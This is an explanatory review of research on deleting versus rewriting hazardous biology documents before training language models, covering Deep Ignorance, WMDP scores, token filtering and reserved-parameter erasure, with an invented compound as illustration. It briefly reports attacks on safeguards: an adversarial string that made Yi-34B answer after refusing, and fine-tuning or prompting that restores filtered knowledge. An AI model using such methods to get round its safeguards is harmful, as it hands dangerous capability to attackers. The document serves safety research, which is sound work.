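# Does Rewriting Hazardous Training Documents Remove Dangerous Knowledge as Well as Deleting Them?

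## What does it mean to delete or rewrite a hazardous document?

A large language model learns most of the facts it can state from the text it is trained on. A small share of the papers, manuals and web pages in that text contains technical detail that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and a model that has learned this detail may pass it on to anyone who asks. Developers can try to prevent this by changing the text before training. They can delete the hazardous documents, or they can have another model rewrite them into something safer and train on the rewrites, which might keep some of the useful science and history that deletion removes.

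### Where the text enters

Training happens in stages, and a hazardous document can enter at more than one of them. Pretraining is the first and longest. The model processes a vast mixed corpus, and training adjusts its weights to improve its predictions of the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad information but little training in how to behave as an assistant.

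Annealing, or midtraining, is a short final stretch of pretraining in which developers switch to higher-quality, more specialised text and lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) until it is close to zero (*ReMiT*, 2026). Usage varies, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) supplied its own working definition because the field had no standard one. The stage matters for hazardous knowledge because the specialised text includes scientific papers. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of deletion, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of annealing text, nearly a quarter of which came from a collection of academic papers. A developer who filters only the web pages will probably miss much of the hazardous material.

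Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more targeted dataset, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly at this stage. Developers delete or rewrite hazardous documents earlier, while preparing the training text.

### How a filter produces a flagged set

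The web corpus in *Deep Ignorance* has about 410 million documents, so O'Brien and colleagues used software to identify the hazardous ones. They built a blocklist of 6,178 terms by having a language model extract key terms from papers on biological threats. Any document containing two or more of those terms went to a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples, which scored it. Documents that scored above a threshold formed the flagged set.

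The blocklist alone takes little compute but is imprecise. In one test it flagged 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were real targets. In the annealing data, adding the classifier cut the flagged share from 9.36% of documents to 4.96%. So a flagged set contains many harmless documents, and how many depends on the filter.

Which documents get flagged also depends on what the filter is for. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which rewrote harmful web text, used two classifiers to score documents from 0 to 5 for harm in general, including hateful and violent content, and kept the higher score. A biology blocklist would flag a dryly written laboratory protocol that might well get a low harm score, and it would miss a racist rant that would get a high one. Because the two filters flag different documents, their results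 are hard to compare even if both sets are deleted or both are rewritten.

### One page, four treatments

Suppose the flagged set includes this page about quellite, a compound that does not exist:

> Quellite is a grey powder whose fumes cause fainting. To make it, dissolve fennic salt in lamp spirit and hold the mixture at 61 degrees for nine hours. Add the ash only when the liquid turns green.

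If the developer deletes the page, the model never trains on it. Developers who want to keep the length of training equal can replace it with other text, as O'Brien and colleagues did. The word "quellite" may still appear elsewhere in the training data, for instance in a news story about an accident, and so may a copy of the recipe that the filter missed. *DETER* (2026), a study of suppressing knowledge during pretraining, likewise notes that a document the classifier misses stays available for ordinary training.

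Rewriting is harder to define than deletion. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as using an aligned model to put unsafe data into a safer form. At least three operations fit that description.

Reframing changes the tone and purpose of the page and keeps its facts:

> A teacher explains why nobody should make quellite, whose fumes cause fainting. The people who make it dissolve fennic salt in lamp spirit, hold the solution at 61 degrees for nine hours and add ash when the liquid turns green. This is dangerous and wrong.

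Maini and colleagues want a rewrite that "preserves the underlying information" and puts it in a context that makes its ethical significance clear. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) use the same rewritten data and say they want a model that "knows about" the topic but is less inclined to act on it.

Stripping keeps the topic and removes the technical facts:

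> Quellite is a grey powder whose fumes cause fainting. People have made it in secret, and the process is slow and easy to get wrong. Anyone who finds some should leave the room and call for help.

Developers can also delete parts of a document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter out individual tokens, which leaves gaps where a rewriting model would have put fluent sentences. Commercial developers already do some of this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filtering to "detect, remove, or redact" content, but the categories it lists are personal data and sexual material, and detection tailored to individual harms is still planned.

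Falsifying keeps the topic and the confident tone but makes the facts wrong:

> Quellite is a grey powder whose fumes cause fainting. To make it, dissolve fennic salt in marsh oil and hold the mixture at 84 degrees for two hours. Add the ash only when the liquid turns red.

O'Brien and colleagues tested two strengths of rewriting. In the weaker version, the rewriting model replaced key numbers, names and advanced terms with plausible but wrong ones. In the stronger version, it kept the subject of each paragraph but replaced the facts with school-level vocabulary about the parts of a cell, which left the text close to nonsense.

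These operations should produce very different models. The table lists predictions for a model with no refusal training. They assume that the model learns what its training text contains and that every page about quellite gets the same treatment, since a single page seen once may have little effect.

| Treatment | Asked for the temperature | Asked for help making quellite |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answers 61 | Helps, correctly |
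| Deletion | Guesses | Invents steps, or has nothing to offer |
| Reframing | Answers 61 | More likely to warn or decline, though it has the recipe |
| Stripping | Guesses | More likely to warn or decline, and has no recipe |
| Falsifying | Answers 84 | Helps, wrongly |

A result for one kind of rewriting is therefore weak evidence about the others. If someone shows that a model trained on stripped documents lacks the hazardous knowledge, a developer who reframes documents instead can't assume the same will be true of their model.

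In practice, the kinds of rewriting also overlap. In an example from Maini and colleagues, the original is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with a caption describing the three victims. The rewrite is a conversation in which a child asks a parent about an old picture. The rewriting model was told to keep the essential facts, but the part of the rewrite printed in the paper omits most of them, including the city, the year and the number of victims. It also says the victims hang from trees, a detail that is not in the original. The description by Sam and colleagues contains a similar tension, because rewrites are supposed to preserve domain knowledge and also explain when people may discuss the topic "at a high level". For quellite, the figure of 61 degrees is domain knowledge, but it is not high-level. To judge what a rewrite can teach, readers need to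 see the rewritten text as well as the instructions behind it.

### Knowledge and propensity

The last two columns of the table measure knowledge and propensity. Knowledge is what a model can correctly state or recognise in a test designed to draw out as much as possible. Propensity is what the model tends to do, such as complying with a harmful request or refusing it.

A model can have hazardous knowledge without being willing to share it, and it can be willing to help without having the knowledge. A model trained on the reframed page may have learned the temperature but decline to give it, while a model trained without the page may readily produce an incorrect recipe, with a temperature of 75 degrees and no ash. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that knowledge and willingness also respond differently to changes in training data. Precise scientific facts come from a small subset of documents,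 so removing those documents can remove the facts. Toxicity, or a willingness to attempt a harmful task, doesn't require precise facts. This is a hypothesis, but it is a good reason not to use either knowledge or willingness as a measure of the other.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which trains models to refuse selectively, points out that after developers try to remove a model's knowledge, its wrong answers may still contain usable hazardous information. For example, a quellite recipe could give the wrong temperature but list the steps in the right order.

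### How researchers measure each one

A direct test of dangerous knowledge would itself list dangerous facts, so researchers test proxy knowledge, which is harmless expert knowledge that stands in for the dangerous kind. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard public test, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, written by specialists and screened for sensitive content. Each question concerns a precursor, a neighbour or a component of hazardous knowledge. For quellite, a precursor might be general skill in handling fennic salts, a neighbour might be the recipe for a similar but harmless powder, and a component might be the fact that lamp spirit dissolves the salt.

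WMDP-Bio is the biology part of WMDP, and its topics include virology, the history of biological weapons and the use of viruses to carry genes into cells. The paper's version has 1,520 questions, but O'Brien and colleagues used one with 1,273, so scores from different papers may be based on different sets of questions. Every question has four options, so blind guessing gets 25%. Li, Pan and colleagues argue that a low score means more than a high one, because a model that fails probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, while a model that passes may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. That makes the test suitable for comparing deletion and rewriting, where the aim is to detect missing knowledge. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the questions right, without any knowledge of biology.

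Other experiments, including those in *DETER* and those by Rathi and Radford, use medicine as the proxy. *DETER* warns that results for medical knowledge, in models of up to about a billion parameters, do not establish what would happen with truly hazardous capabilities. The same doubt applies to every proxy, including WMDP-Bio.

The usual measure of propensity is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or attempted attacks that end with the model complying. Researchers disagree about what counts as complying. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 papers on provoking harmful outputs from models, 66 of which report this rate. It also compares eight automated evaluators on identical responses. For 520 responses from one model, one evaluator gave a rate of 1.9% and another gave 7.7%. Some evaluators count any response that is not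 a refusal. The paper's own criterion for requests about weapons or hacking counts a response as a success if it supplies steps, "even if the steps would not work".

By that standard, the invented quellite recipe is a successful attack, and a refusal from a model that knows the real one is a failed attack. The benchmark paper reports a real refusal of this kind, from the open model Yi-34B, which scored 76.3% on WMDP-Bio but refused a direct question from the same field. The refusal would have lowered an attack success rate even though the model had the knowledge. When the researchers added a machine-optimised string of characters to the question, the model complied, although the opening of its answer, as printed in the paper, does little more than restate the question. An evaluator that checks only for refusals would still have counted that answer as a successful attack.

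So the attack success rate can fall even if the model loses no knowledge. This is a problem because most tests of rewriting report that rate, including those by Maini and colleagues and by Li, Tang and colleagues, who compared filtering with rewriting in an invented world of compounds and their effects. *Deep Ignorance* instead measured knowledge, using WMDP-Bio to test deletion. It also tested whether falsifying documents removes knowledge, but it did not test reframing or stripping, which a developer hoping to save useful content would be more likely to choose.

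The missing comparison would train several models that differ only in how one flagged set of documents is handled. One model would train with the documents left in, another with them deleted, and others with each kind of rewrite in their place. This would test whether models trained on the rewrites have as little hazardous knowledge as the model trained without the documents.

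## What does Deep Ignorance show about deletion?

Two of the models in that comparison already exist. O'Brien and colleagues trained one language model with the flagged documents left in and several more with them deleted, and kept the rest of the training the same. Some commercial developers had already mentioned filtering their data for safety, but O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that none had explained how they filtered, how much they removed or what difference it made. The research group EleutherAI, which publishes open models, ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

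### A deliberately wide net

To build their filters, O'Brien and colleagues started with 24,453 scientific papers that Li, Pan and colleagues had collected for WMDP as examples of proxy knowledge about biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues drew the blocklist terms from 15,231 of these papers, then had a language model check whether each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. A term stayed on the blocklist only if at least 40% of its appearances were in the threat papers rather than in general biology papers.

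The 6,178 surviving terms still cover a lot of ordinary medicine. A random sample includes "microcephaly", "inactivated vaccine" and "firefly luciferase", a glowing protein that laboratories use as a marker.

The second stage is a classifier, ModernBERT-Large, which the researchers trained on 198,184 labelled documents. Nearly all their expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so they worried that the classifier would miss the same knowledge in a lecture or a news article. To prevent this, they had a language model rewrite each hazardous paper three times, as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. They instructed it to keep all the technical terms and numbers in the lecture and the article.

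These lectures and articles are reframed documents, like the teacher's warning about quellite. The researchers labelled them hazardous and used them to teach the classifier what to remove. So they assumed that a dangerous fact stays dangerous when the framing changes, but they didn't test what a large model would learn from the reframed versions.

The researchers set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105, so they deleted a whole document if any passage in it had more than about a 1% probability of being hazardous. They chose to over-filter because they preferred losing harmless documents to keeping hazardous ones.

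Deep Ignorance uses two main filters. The strong filter deletes every document the blocklist catches, which came to 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents. The weak filter does the same to the pretraining data, but it deletes annealing documents only if the classifier also flags them, which nearly halved the share removed from the annealing data.

Most of the documents deleted from the annealing data were scientific papers or web pages. Random samples from the weak filter's deletions include a study of blood cells in hepatitis B patients and a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease. They also include a news story about oil prices that mentions Covid, an encyclopaedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about disguising compiled code. The researchers didn't measure the filters' error rate on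 the real training data because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. They think the false-alarm rate is high.

If many of the flagged documents are harmless, a developer can keep them by using a more precise filter instead of rewriting them. Rewriting has an advantage over filtering only for documents that mix hazardous detail with something worth keeping.

### Keeping the amount of training equal

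All the models have 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and the same architecture as Pythia 6.9B, an earlier EleutherAI model. One full training run took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips. The compute contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000.

Deletion shortens the corpus, and a model that trains on less text might know less about everything. To avoid this, O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the filtered data so that the filtered models trained on 550 billion tokens, as many as the unfiltered one. The strong filter removed 8.42% of documents. If these were of average length, pretraining took about 1 ÷ (1 − 0.0842), or 1.09, passes through the remaining data. The true figure may be a little higher, because longer documents are more likely to contain two blocked terms. The filtered models therefore trained on a small part of the harmless text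 twice, which seems unlikely to have changed the results much.

Deleting biology papers from the annealing data also lowers the share of science in the mix. For the weak filter, the researchers replaced the deleted documents with others that the blocklist had caught but the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text roughly constant. A lower score on hazardous biology is therefore less likely to be due to a general shortage of science.

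According to EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* page, which documents the released models, all training settings except the filtering were identical, so differences between the models should come from the filtering. This design isolates the effect of deleting the whole flagged set, but it can't separate the effect of deleting the truly hazardous papers from that of deleting the medical and general text flagged with them.

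### What happened to the knowledge

Deep Ignorance measures proxy knowledge with two versions of WMDP-Bio. The robust multiple-choice version keeps the 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. The cloze version has 1,076 questions and does not show the model the list of options. Instead, the model's choice is whichever of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability, adjusted for length. Random guessing would score 25% on both versions.

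In the table, "both stages" means the blocklist followed by the classifier. MMLU is an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, and the general average combines it with three tests of common sense and reading. All scores are EleutherAI's.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Robust multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
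| Both stages, threshold 0.5 | Both stages, threshold 0.5 | 38.02% | 29.37% | 44.13% | 55.83% |
| Both stages | Blocklist only | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% | 56.22% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |
| Blocklist only (weak filter) | Both stages | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Blocklist only (strong filter) | Blocklist only | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |

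Every filter lowered both knowledge scores. The strong filter lowered the cloze score by 11.9 points, to chance. It lowered the multiple-choice score by 7.6 points, from 18 points above chance to about 10, which removed a little over 40% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing.

The drop of 7.6 points is too large to be luck in the choice of questions. A score near 35% on 868 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points (the square root of 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 868), and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.3, less than a third of the drop. The differences between the filters are too small to rank them. The last four rows of the table span less than 3 points on either test, so the weak filter's lower multiple-choice score compared with the strong filter's probably reflects chance. O'Brien and colleagues also released only one model for each combination,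 which leaves open how much the scores would change if they repeated the training.

It is less clear why the multiple-choice score stays above chance. The filtered models may have learned some of the answers from general biology that the filters left in, or from hazardous documents that the filters missed. Even with the easiest questions removed, the models may also be using clues in the answer options. The cloze test gives fewer such clues, which would explain the lower scores, but it is also harder. Even the unfiltered model got only 36% on it, so a model could know something about these subjects and still score at chance.

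Deep Ignorance rules out lost practice with multiple-choice questions as the explanation for the weak-filter model's lower score. The researchers gave both that model and the unfiltered model extra training on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after running the blocklist over the documents. Both models gained about 2 points, and the gap between them stayed at nearly 10 points.

The filter with the 0.5 threshold deleted only 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of annealing documents, yet it lowered scores on each test by about 60% as much as the strong filter did. A small set of obviously hazardous documents therefore seems to supply much of the knowledge, while the rest seems to come from a far larger set that the classifier scored as less suspicious. A developer who rewrote only the small set, however well, would leave the larger one untouched.

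The models saved before annealing help show when the knowledge was learned. The unfiltered model scored 36.06% on the cloze test at the end of pretraining, and annealing on a mix rich in academic papers raised this by only 0.28 points. Its multiple-choice score rose by 4.72 points during annealing, but the strong-filter model's rose by 2.08 without the flagged papers. Some of the gain may therefore come from getting better at answering questions, since the annealing data contains many question-answering exercises. No model in the grid combined filtered pretraining with unfiltered annealing, or the reverse, so the results don't show how much each stage's filter contributed.

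A low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing. The researchers also trained a model on the unfiltered data and then applied circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal activity when text on the unwanted topic appears. With adversarial training added, this model scored 24.44% on the cloze test, the same as the strong-filter model, and 27.42% on multiple choice, much lower than the strong-filter model. But it had trained on every flagged document, and a modest amount of fine-tuning restored its scores. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning for much longer.

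### What deletion cost

O'Brien and colleagues report no apparent net loss of general knowledge outside biology. The table broadly supports them, but the general average is a poor guide to whether filtering helps or harms the model. The weak filter's average is 1.83 points higher than the unfiltered model's, and nearly all of that difference comes from LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores vary widely in these experiments, and annealing alone lowered the unfiltered model's score by about 16 points.

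MMLU scores are steadier, with all five filtered models scoring 0.1 to 1.8 points below the unfiltered one. The test's subjects include virology and medical genetics, which overlap with what the filters target, so part of the loss may be intended. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge a slight fall in MMLU scores under the strong filter. They were surprised that deleting nearly a tenth of the data did so little damage, and concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

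That conclusion weakens the case for rewriting, whose main attraction is that it saves useful content that deletion would remove. But the tests were not designed to detect a loss of specialist knowledge, which matters most here. They cover biology at school and college level, while the deleted papers are research on subjects such as hepatitis and transplant rejection. A medical researcher might notice a difference that doesn't show up in MMLU scores.

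The filters were also cheap to run. The researchers estimate training compute with the formula

C = 8.32 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. This gives about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations for one model. Building the two-stage filter and running it over all the data took about 2.62 × 10²⁰, or 0.83% of that. The weak filter, which uses the classifier only on annealing data, took 0.61%. About half of the larger figure went on generating examples to train the classifier, and a developer would pay for those only once.

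Rewriting the same flagged documents would take more compute than deleting them, because a language model has to read each one and write a replacement. The strong filter flags roughly 42 billion tokens of pretraining text, if flagged documents are of average length. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter. If each rewrite is as long as the original, a rewriting model with 8 billion parameters would add about 4% to the training compute, and one with 70 billion would add more than a third. These figures are rough, and the percentages would be smaller for a developer training a much larger model. Rewriting only the documents flagged at the 0.5 threshold would reduce the added compute by a factor of about nine.

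### What other researchers can use

EleutherAI released 18 models from the project, along with many intermediate versions saved during training. As a precaution, the researchers withheld the documents that the filters removed, so anyone who wants to rewrite those documents would first have to reconstruct the set.

In *Bergson* (2026), which introduces software for tracing a model's abilities back to its training data, the developers fine-tuned Deep Ignorance's strong-filter model on 130 million tokens, mostly from the WMDP papers. They then estimated how much each token had helped the model on the robust questions. When they retrained without the most helpful 10% of tokens, the model's error measure on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% at random. The useful information therefore appears to be concentrated in a small part of the text. This is encouraging for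 stripping, which aims to remove that part, but reframing might well leave it in place. However, the result comes from fine-tuning a finished model, and the pattern might differ in pretraining.

### Why it can't rank deletion against rewriting

Deep Ignorance supports the claim that deletion lowers this kind of knowledge. It does not show that deletion works better than rewriting, because it included no models trained on reframed or stripped documents.

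Deep Ignorance does provide a scale for a future test of rewriting. A model that learned nothing useful from the rewrites should score about the same as the strong-filter model, 35% on multiple choice and 24% on the cloze test. A model that learned everything in the originals from them should score about 43% and 36%. Both ranges are narrow, especially the 8 points on multiple choice, where the standard error of a difference between two models is 2.3 points.

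The range is narrow partly because the unfiltered model didn't know much. The researchers trained it only until it passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test. It scored 43% on the robust questions, while OLMo-2 7B scored 58% and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 65%. Those are public models of similar size that were trained on far more text. A model that learns more from each document might also learn more from whatever a filter misses, but the study can't measure this because it used only one model size.

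The released models are also base models, and EleutherAI warns that they often repeat themselves and don't do what users ask. That is acceptable for studying knowledge, but reframing is meant mainly to change propensity, and testing that would require training the models further.

A commenter on *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (O'Brien, 2026) also worried that a capable model might work out deleted knowledge from the general science it still has. A proxy test like WMDP-Bio mostly measures recall, so it would do little to detect this.

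Writing in autumn 2026, lead researcher O'Brien worried that the paper had "painted a too rosy picture" of filtering and should have put more weight on its failures. An attacker with a copy of the model can fine-tune it on the missing material or supply that material in the prompt. O'Brien also expects aggressive filtering to become less effective as models improve. This is a criticism of deletion as a complete safeguard for open models, and it doesn't change the measured drop in knowledge. It also applies to rewriting, since a model trained on rewritten pages could acquire the missing facts in the same two ways.

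All of this evidence concerns biology, in English, at a single model size. Programming might be a harder case, because the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write it. O'Brien thinks separating the two may be difficult, but had expected the same of biology.

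## What do other filtering experiments add?

Three other experiments, all with authors at the AI developer Anthropic, vary the subject, the size of the models and the unit of deletion. *Deep Ignorance* always deleted whole documents. None of the three tests rewriting, but they help with building the model trained without the flagged documents, which a comparison with rewriting would need.

### A good classifier that made a bad filter

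Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered pretraining data for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of finding it. The method that needed the least compute searched for names on a list of sensitive terms. Another that needed little compute learned which words and word pairs mark a harmful document. A third used two language models, one of them trained on harmful text, and flagged any document that this model predicted much better than the other did. The others included a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples and a much larger one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules about what counts as harmful.

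The researchers had no labelled documents to test these on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU to produce harmless documents, and a version of it without refusal training answered WMDP questions to produce harmful ones. On this test the prompted Sonnet came first, with an F1 score of 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model came second with 0.94. (F1 combines the share of harmful documents a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.)

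Sonnet was too expensive to run over every document, so the researchers scanned the corpus with the small model and, in one variant, added Sonnet as a second step. That variant failed, because models trained on its output did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained with no filtering. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the generated ones. The filters' ranking on generated documents did not predict which one would remove knowledge, so anyone building a deletion arm should probably train a small model on the filtered data before paying to train the large one.

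The researchers measured each filter's effect by pretraining pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both datasets had the same number of examples. This avoids the repeated documents in *Deep Ignorance*, but the filtered model trains on some harmless documents that aren't in the unfiltered model's data.

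The best filter, which was the small fine-tuned model alone, reduced performance on WMDP questions by 33% relative to chance. Chen and colleagues calculate this from

relative score = (filtered accuracy − 25%) ÷ (unfiltered accuracy − 25%)

where 25% is the score from guessing. The unfiltered model got 33.7% of the questions right, 8.7 points better than guessing, and the filtered model got 30.8%, which is 5.8 points better. Dividing 5.8 by 8.7 gives 0.67, so filtering removed a third of the lead over guessing. In absolute terms the score fell by 2.9 points. A reader who took "33%" to mean that the score itself fell by a third would expect about 22%, which is worse than chance.

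The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed a similar proportion of its model's lead, a little over 40%, but that came to 7.6 points because the unfiltered model knew more. The wider gap makes partial removal much easier to detect. If a model trained on rewrites kept half of the knowledge that filtering removes, it would score only about 1.5 points away from either the filtered or the unfiltered model in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

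Each accuracy has an error of plus or minus 0.4 points, which the researchers don't define. One pass through all 3,668 questions in the final version of WMDP would have a sampling error of about 0.8 points, so the 0.4 probably describes something else, such as variation between repeated runs. If the 0.4 is a standard error for each accuracy, the true reduction could plausibly be between 22% and 44%. The researchers also tried several thresholds and used the same kind of questions to choose between filters, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

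Performance on MMLU, code and prose did not drop significantly at the chosen filtering threshold. Maths scores were too noisy to support firm conclusions. With more aggressive filtering, performance on ordinary chemistry and biology fell first.

### Deleting tokens instead of documents

A paper on hepatitis may contain two hazardous paragraphs and twenty useful ones, but a document filter has to keep or delete the whole paper. Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering smaller pieces of text works better. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

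Rathi and Radford first labelled individual tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of them with a recognisable meaning. About 600 of these features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, then spread the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. This lets the filter catch a whole phrase, such as "insert the catheter", as well as the obvious keyword. The procedure was too slow for the full corpus, so they trained a faster classifier to imitate it.

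They then handled the medical tokens in two ways. With masking, the model still reads those tokens, but training doesn't adjust it to predict them. Removal also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never reads them. On the quellite page, masking would let the model see "61 degrees" as context for the next sentence, while removal would hide the figure.

Rathi and Radford varied how much training text they filtered, from 3% to 50% of all tokens, in models with 521 million parameters. They measured loss, or how badly a model predicts a text. Token filtering raised loss on biology papers less than document filtering did when both methods raised loss on medical papers by the same amount.

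Their best-known result is that token removal caused a 7,000-fold compute slowdown. They estimated that an unfiltered model could match the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model's loss on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew steadily with model size.

The 7,000-fold figure is less precise than it looks, because it seems to depend on extending the trend line past the data. Training compute for models like these grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so the largest model used about 900 times as much as the smallest. An unfiltered model with 7,000 times less compute than the largest would be smaller than any in the experiment. Loss also falls slowly as compute grows, so a huge difference in compute can correspond to a fairly modest difference in loss, and the figure doesn't mean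 that the filtered model knows 7,000 times less medicine.

Masking acts directly on loss, so measuring loss favors it. Rathi and Radford therefore also gave the largest models medical exams. Models trained with either kind of filter scored around chance on Indian entrance exams and on questions in the style of the US licensing exam, so the exams barely distinguished a 30-fold slowdown from a 7,000-fold one. The difference was clearer in open-ended answers to consumer health questions, which Claude Sonnet 4 judged. Token filtering made these answers about ten times less likely to be correct, and document filtering had a milder effect.

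A model trained with the hazardous documents deleted and one trained with them rewritten may have learned different things even if both score at chance. The models also have to be large enough for the test. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller models did so badly on the exams, even when trained on unfiltered data, that the exams could not show any effect of filtering.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

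A model with no medical knowledge may still invent medical advice, so a developer might want it to refuse instead. Some earlier research on toxic text found that models trained on less of it were harder to teach to handle toxic requests. Rathi and Radford checked whether models that lack knowledge of a subject are also harder to teach to refuse questions about it. They fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both.

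The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering learned poorly to tell health questions from ordinary requests, and refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

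The encouraging finding applies to token filtering. Researchers comparing deletion with rewriting would probably delete whole documents, and the evidence on that method is discouraging, though it comes from one small model. If they measure propensity in the deletion arm, they should include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses nearly everything would look very safe.

Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a filtered model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. Toxicity is harder because the same words also appear in harmless contexts. As evidence, they report that filtered models could tell medical tokens from others nearly as well as the unfiltered model, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Document filtering leaves scattered medical terms in the remaining pages, which might make familiar and unfamiliar text harder to tell apart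 and explain the poor result, but this is a guess.

### What missed documents do

All these filters make mistakes. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of missed documents in a domain they could label perfectly. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on simple stories in English and Spanish, and treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove. This let them set the exact share of Spanish stories that the filter would miss.

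Filtering was fragile, because the model became much better at predicting Spanish when the filter missed even a few stories. A filter that catches 99% of the Spanish would still leave about 7 million Spanish tokens in this training data.

Shilov and colleagues compared filtering with a method that gathers unwanted knowledge, in this case Spanish, in one part of the network and then erases it. They reserved a small part of the network for Spanish, including one of the 32 attention heads (components that relate tokens to one another) in each layer. Training on stories labelled as Spanish changed only the reserved parameters. For some of the English stories, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

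The advantage of this method is that training on an unlabelled Spanish story mostly changes the reserved part of the network, which already handles Spanish, even though it can change any part. The researchers confirmed this by measuring how strongly training on each kind of story affected each group of parameters.

They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the network. They first trained ordinary models on the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, to see how loss changed with the number of Spanish tokens. When the labels missed 20% of the Spanish stories, or 144 million tokens, the model with the reserved part erased predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage is the ratio of the second number to the first, or about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model trains normally on everything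 the filter misses.

The same kind of curve would be useful in a study of rewriting. Researchers could train several models with different shares of the flagged originals left in, then report that a model trained on rewrites has as much dangerous knowledge as one trained on, say, 5% of the originals. That would be easier to interpret than a difference of a few points on a multiple-choice test.

Spanish is probably an extreme case, because every Spanish story teaches vocabulary and grammar that help with every other, whereas a missed page about quellite teaches little about other compounds. Shilov and colleagues' second experiment is closer to hazardous science. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. One filter deleted only the articles that Wikipedia's own classifier labelled as biology. A broader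 filter also deleted medicine, chemistry and earth science. It removed more biological knowledge, perhaps because those articles contain a good deal of biology, but it also did more harm to knowledge of the neighbouring subjects. The reserved-parameter method removed more biology than either filter, though it needed about 5% more compute to reach the same general performance.

These small models were too weak for a test like WMDP, so Shilov and colleagues measured loss instead. Still, the results point to a problem for any comparison of deletion with rewriting. Suppose that 100 pages give the temperature for making quellite, a filter finds 90 of them, and a model needs to see the figure about ten times to learn it. A model trained with the 90 pages deleted still learns the temperature from the ten missed pages. A model trained with the 90 pages reframed also learns it, and could do so from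 either the reframed pages or the missed ones. Both models correctly answer 61, and the researchers conclude that reframing is as safe as deletion, even though the reframed pages would have taught the temperature on their own.

One remedy for a weak classifier is to filter more aggressively. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. But a weak classifier was still useful if they lowered its threshold enough to remove nearly all of the medical text, along with a lot of harmless text. Sufficiently large models could still learn the harmless subjects from what was left, though they performed somewhat worse overall.

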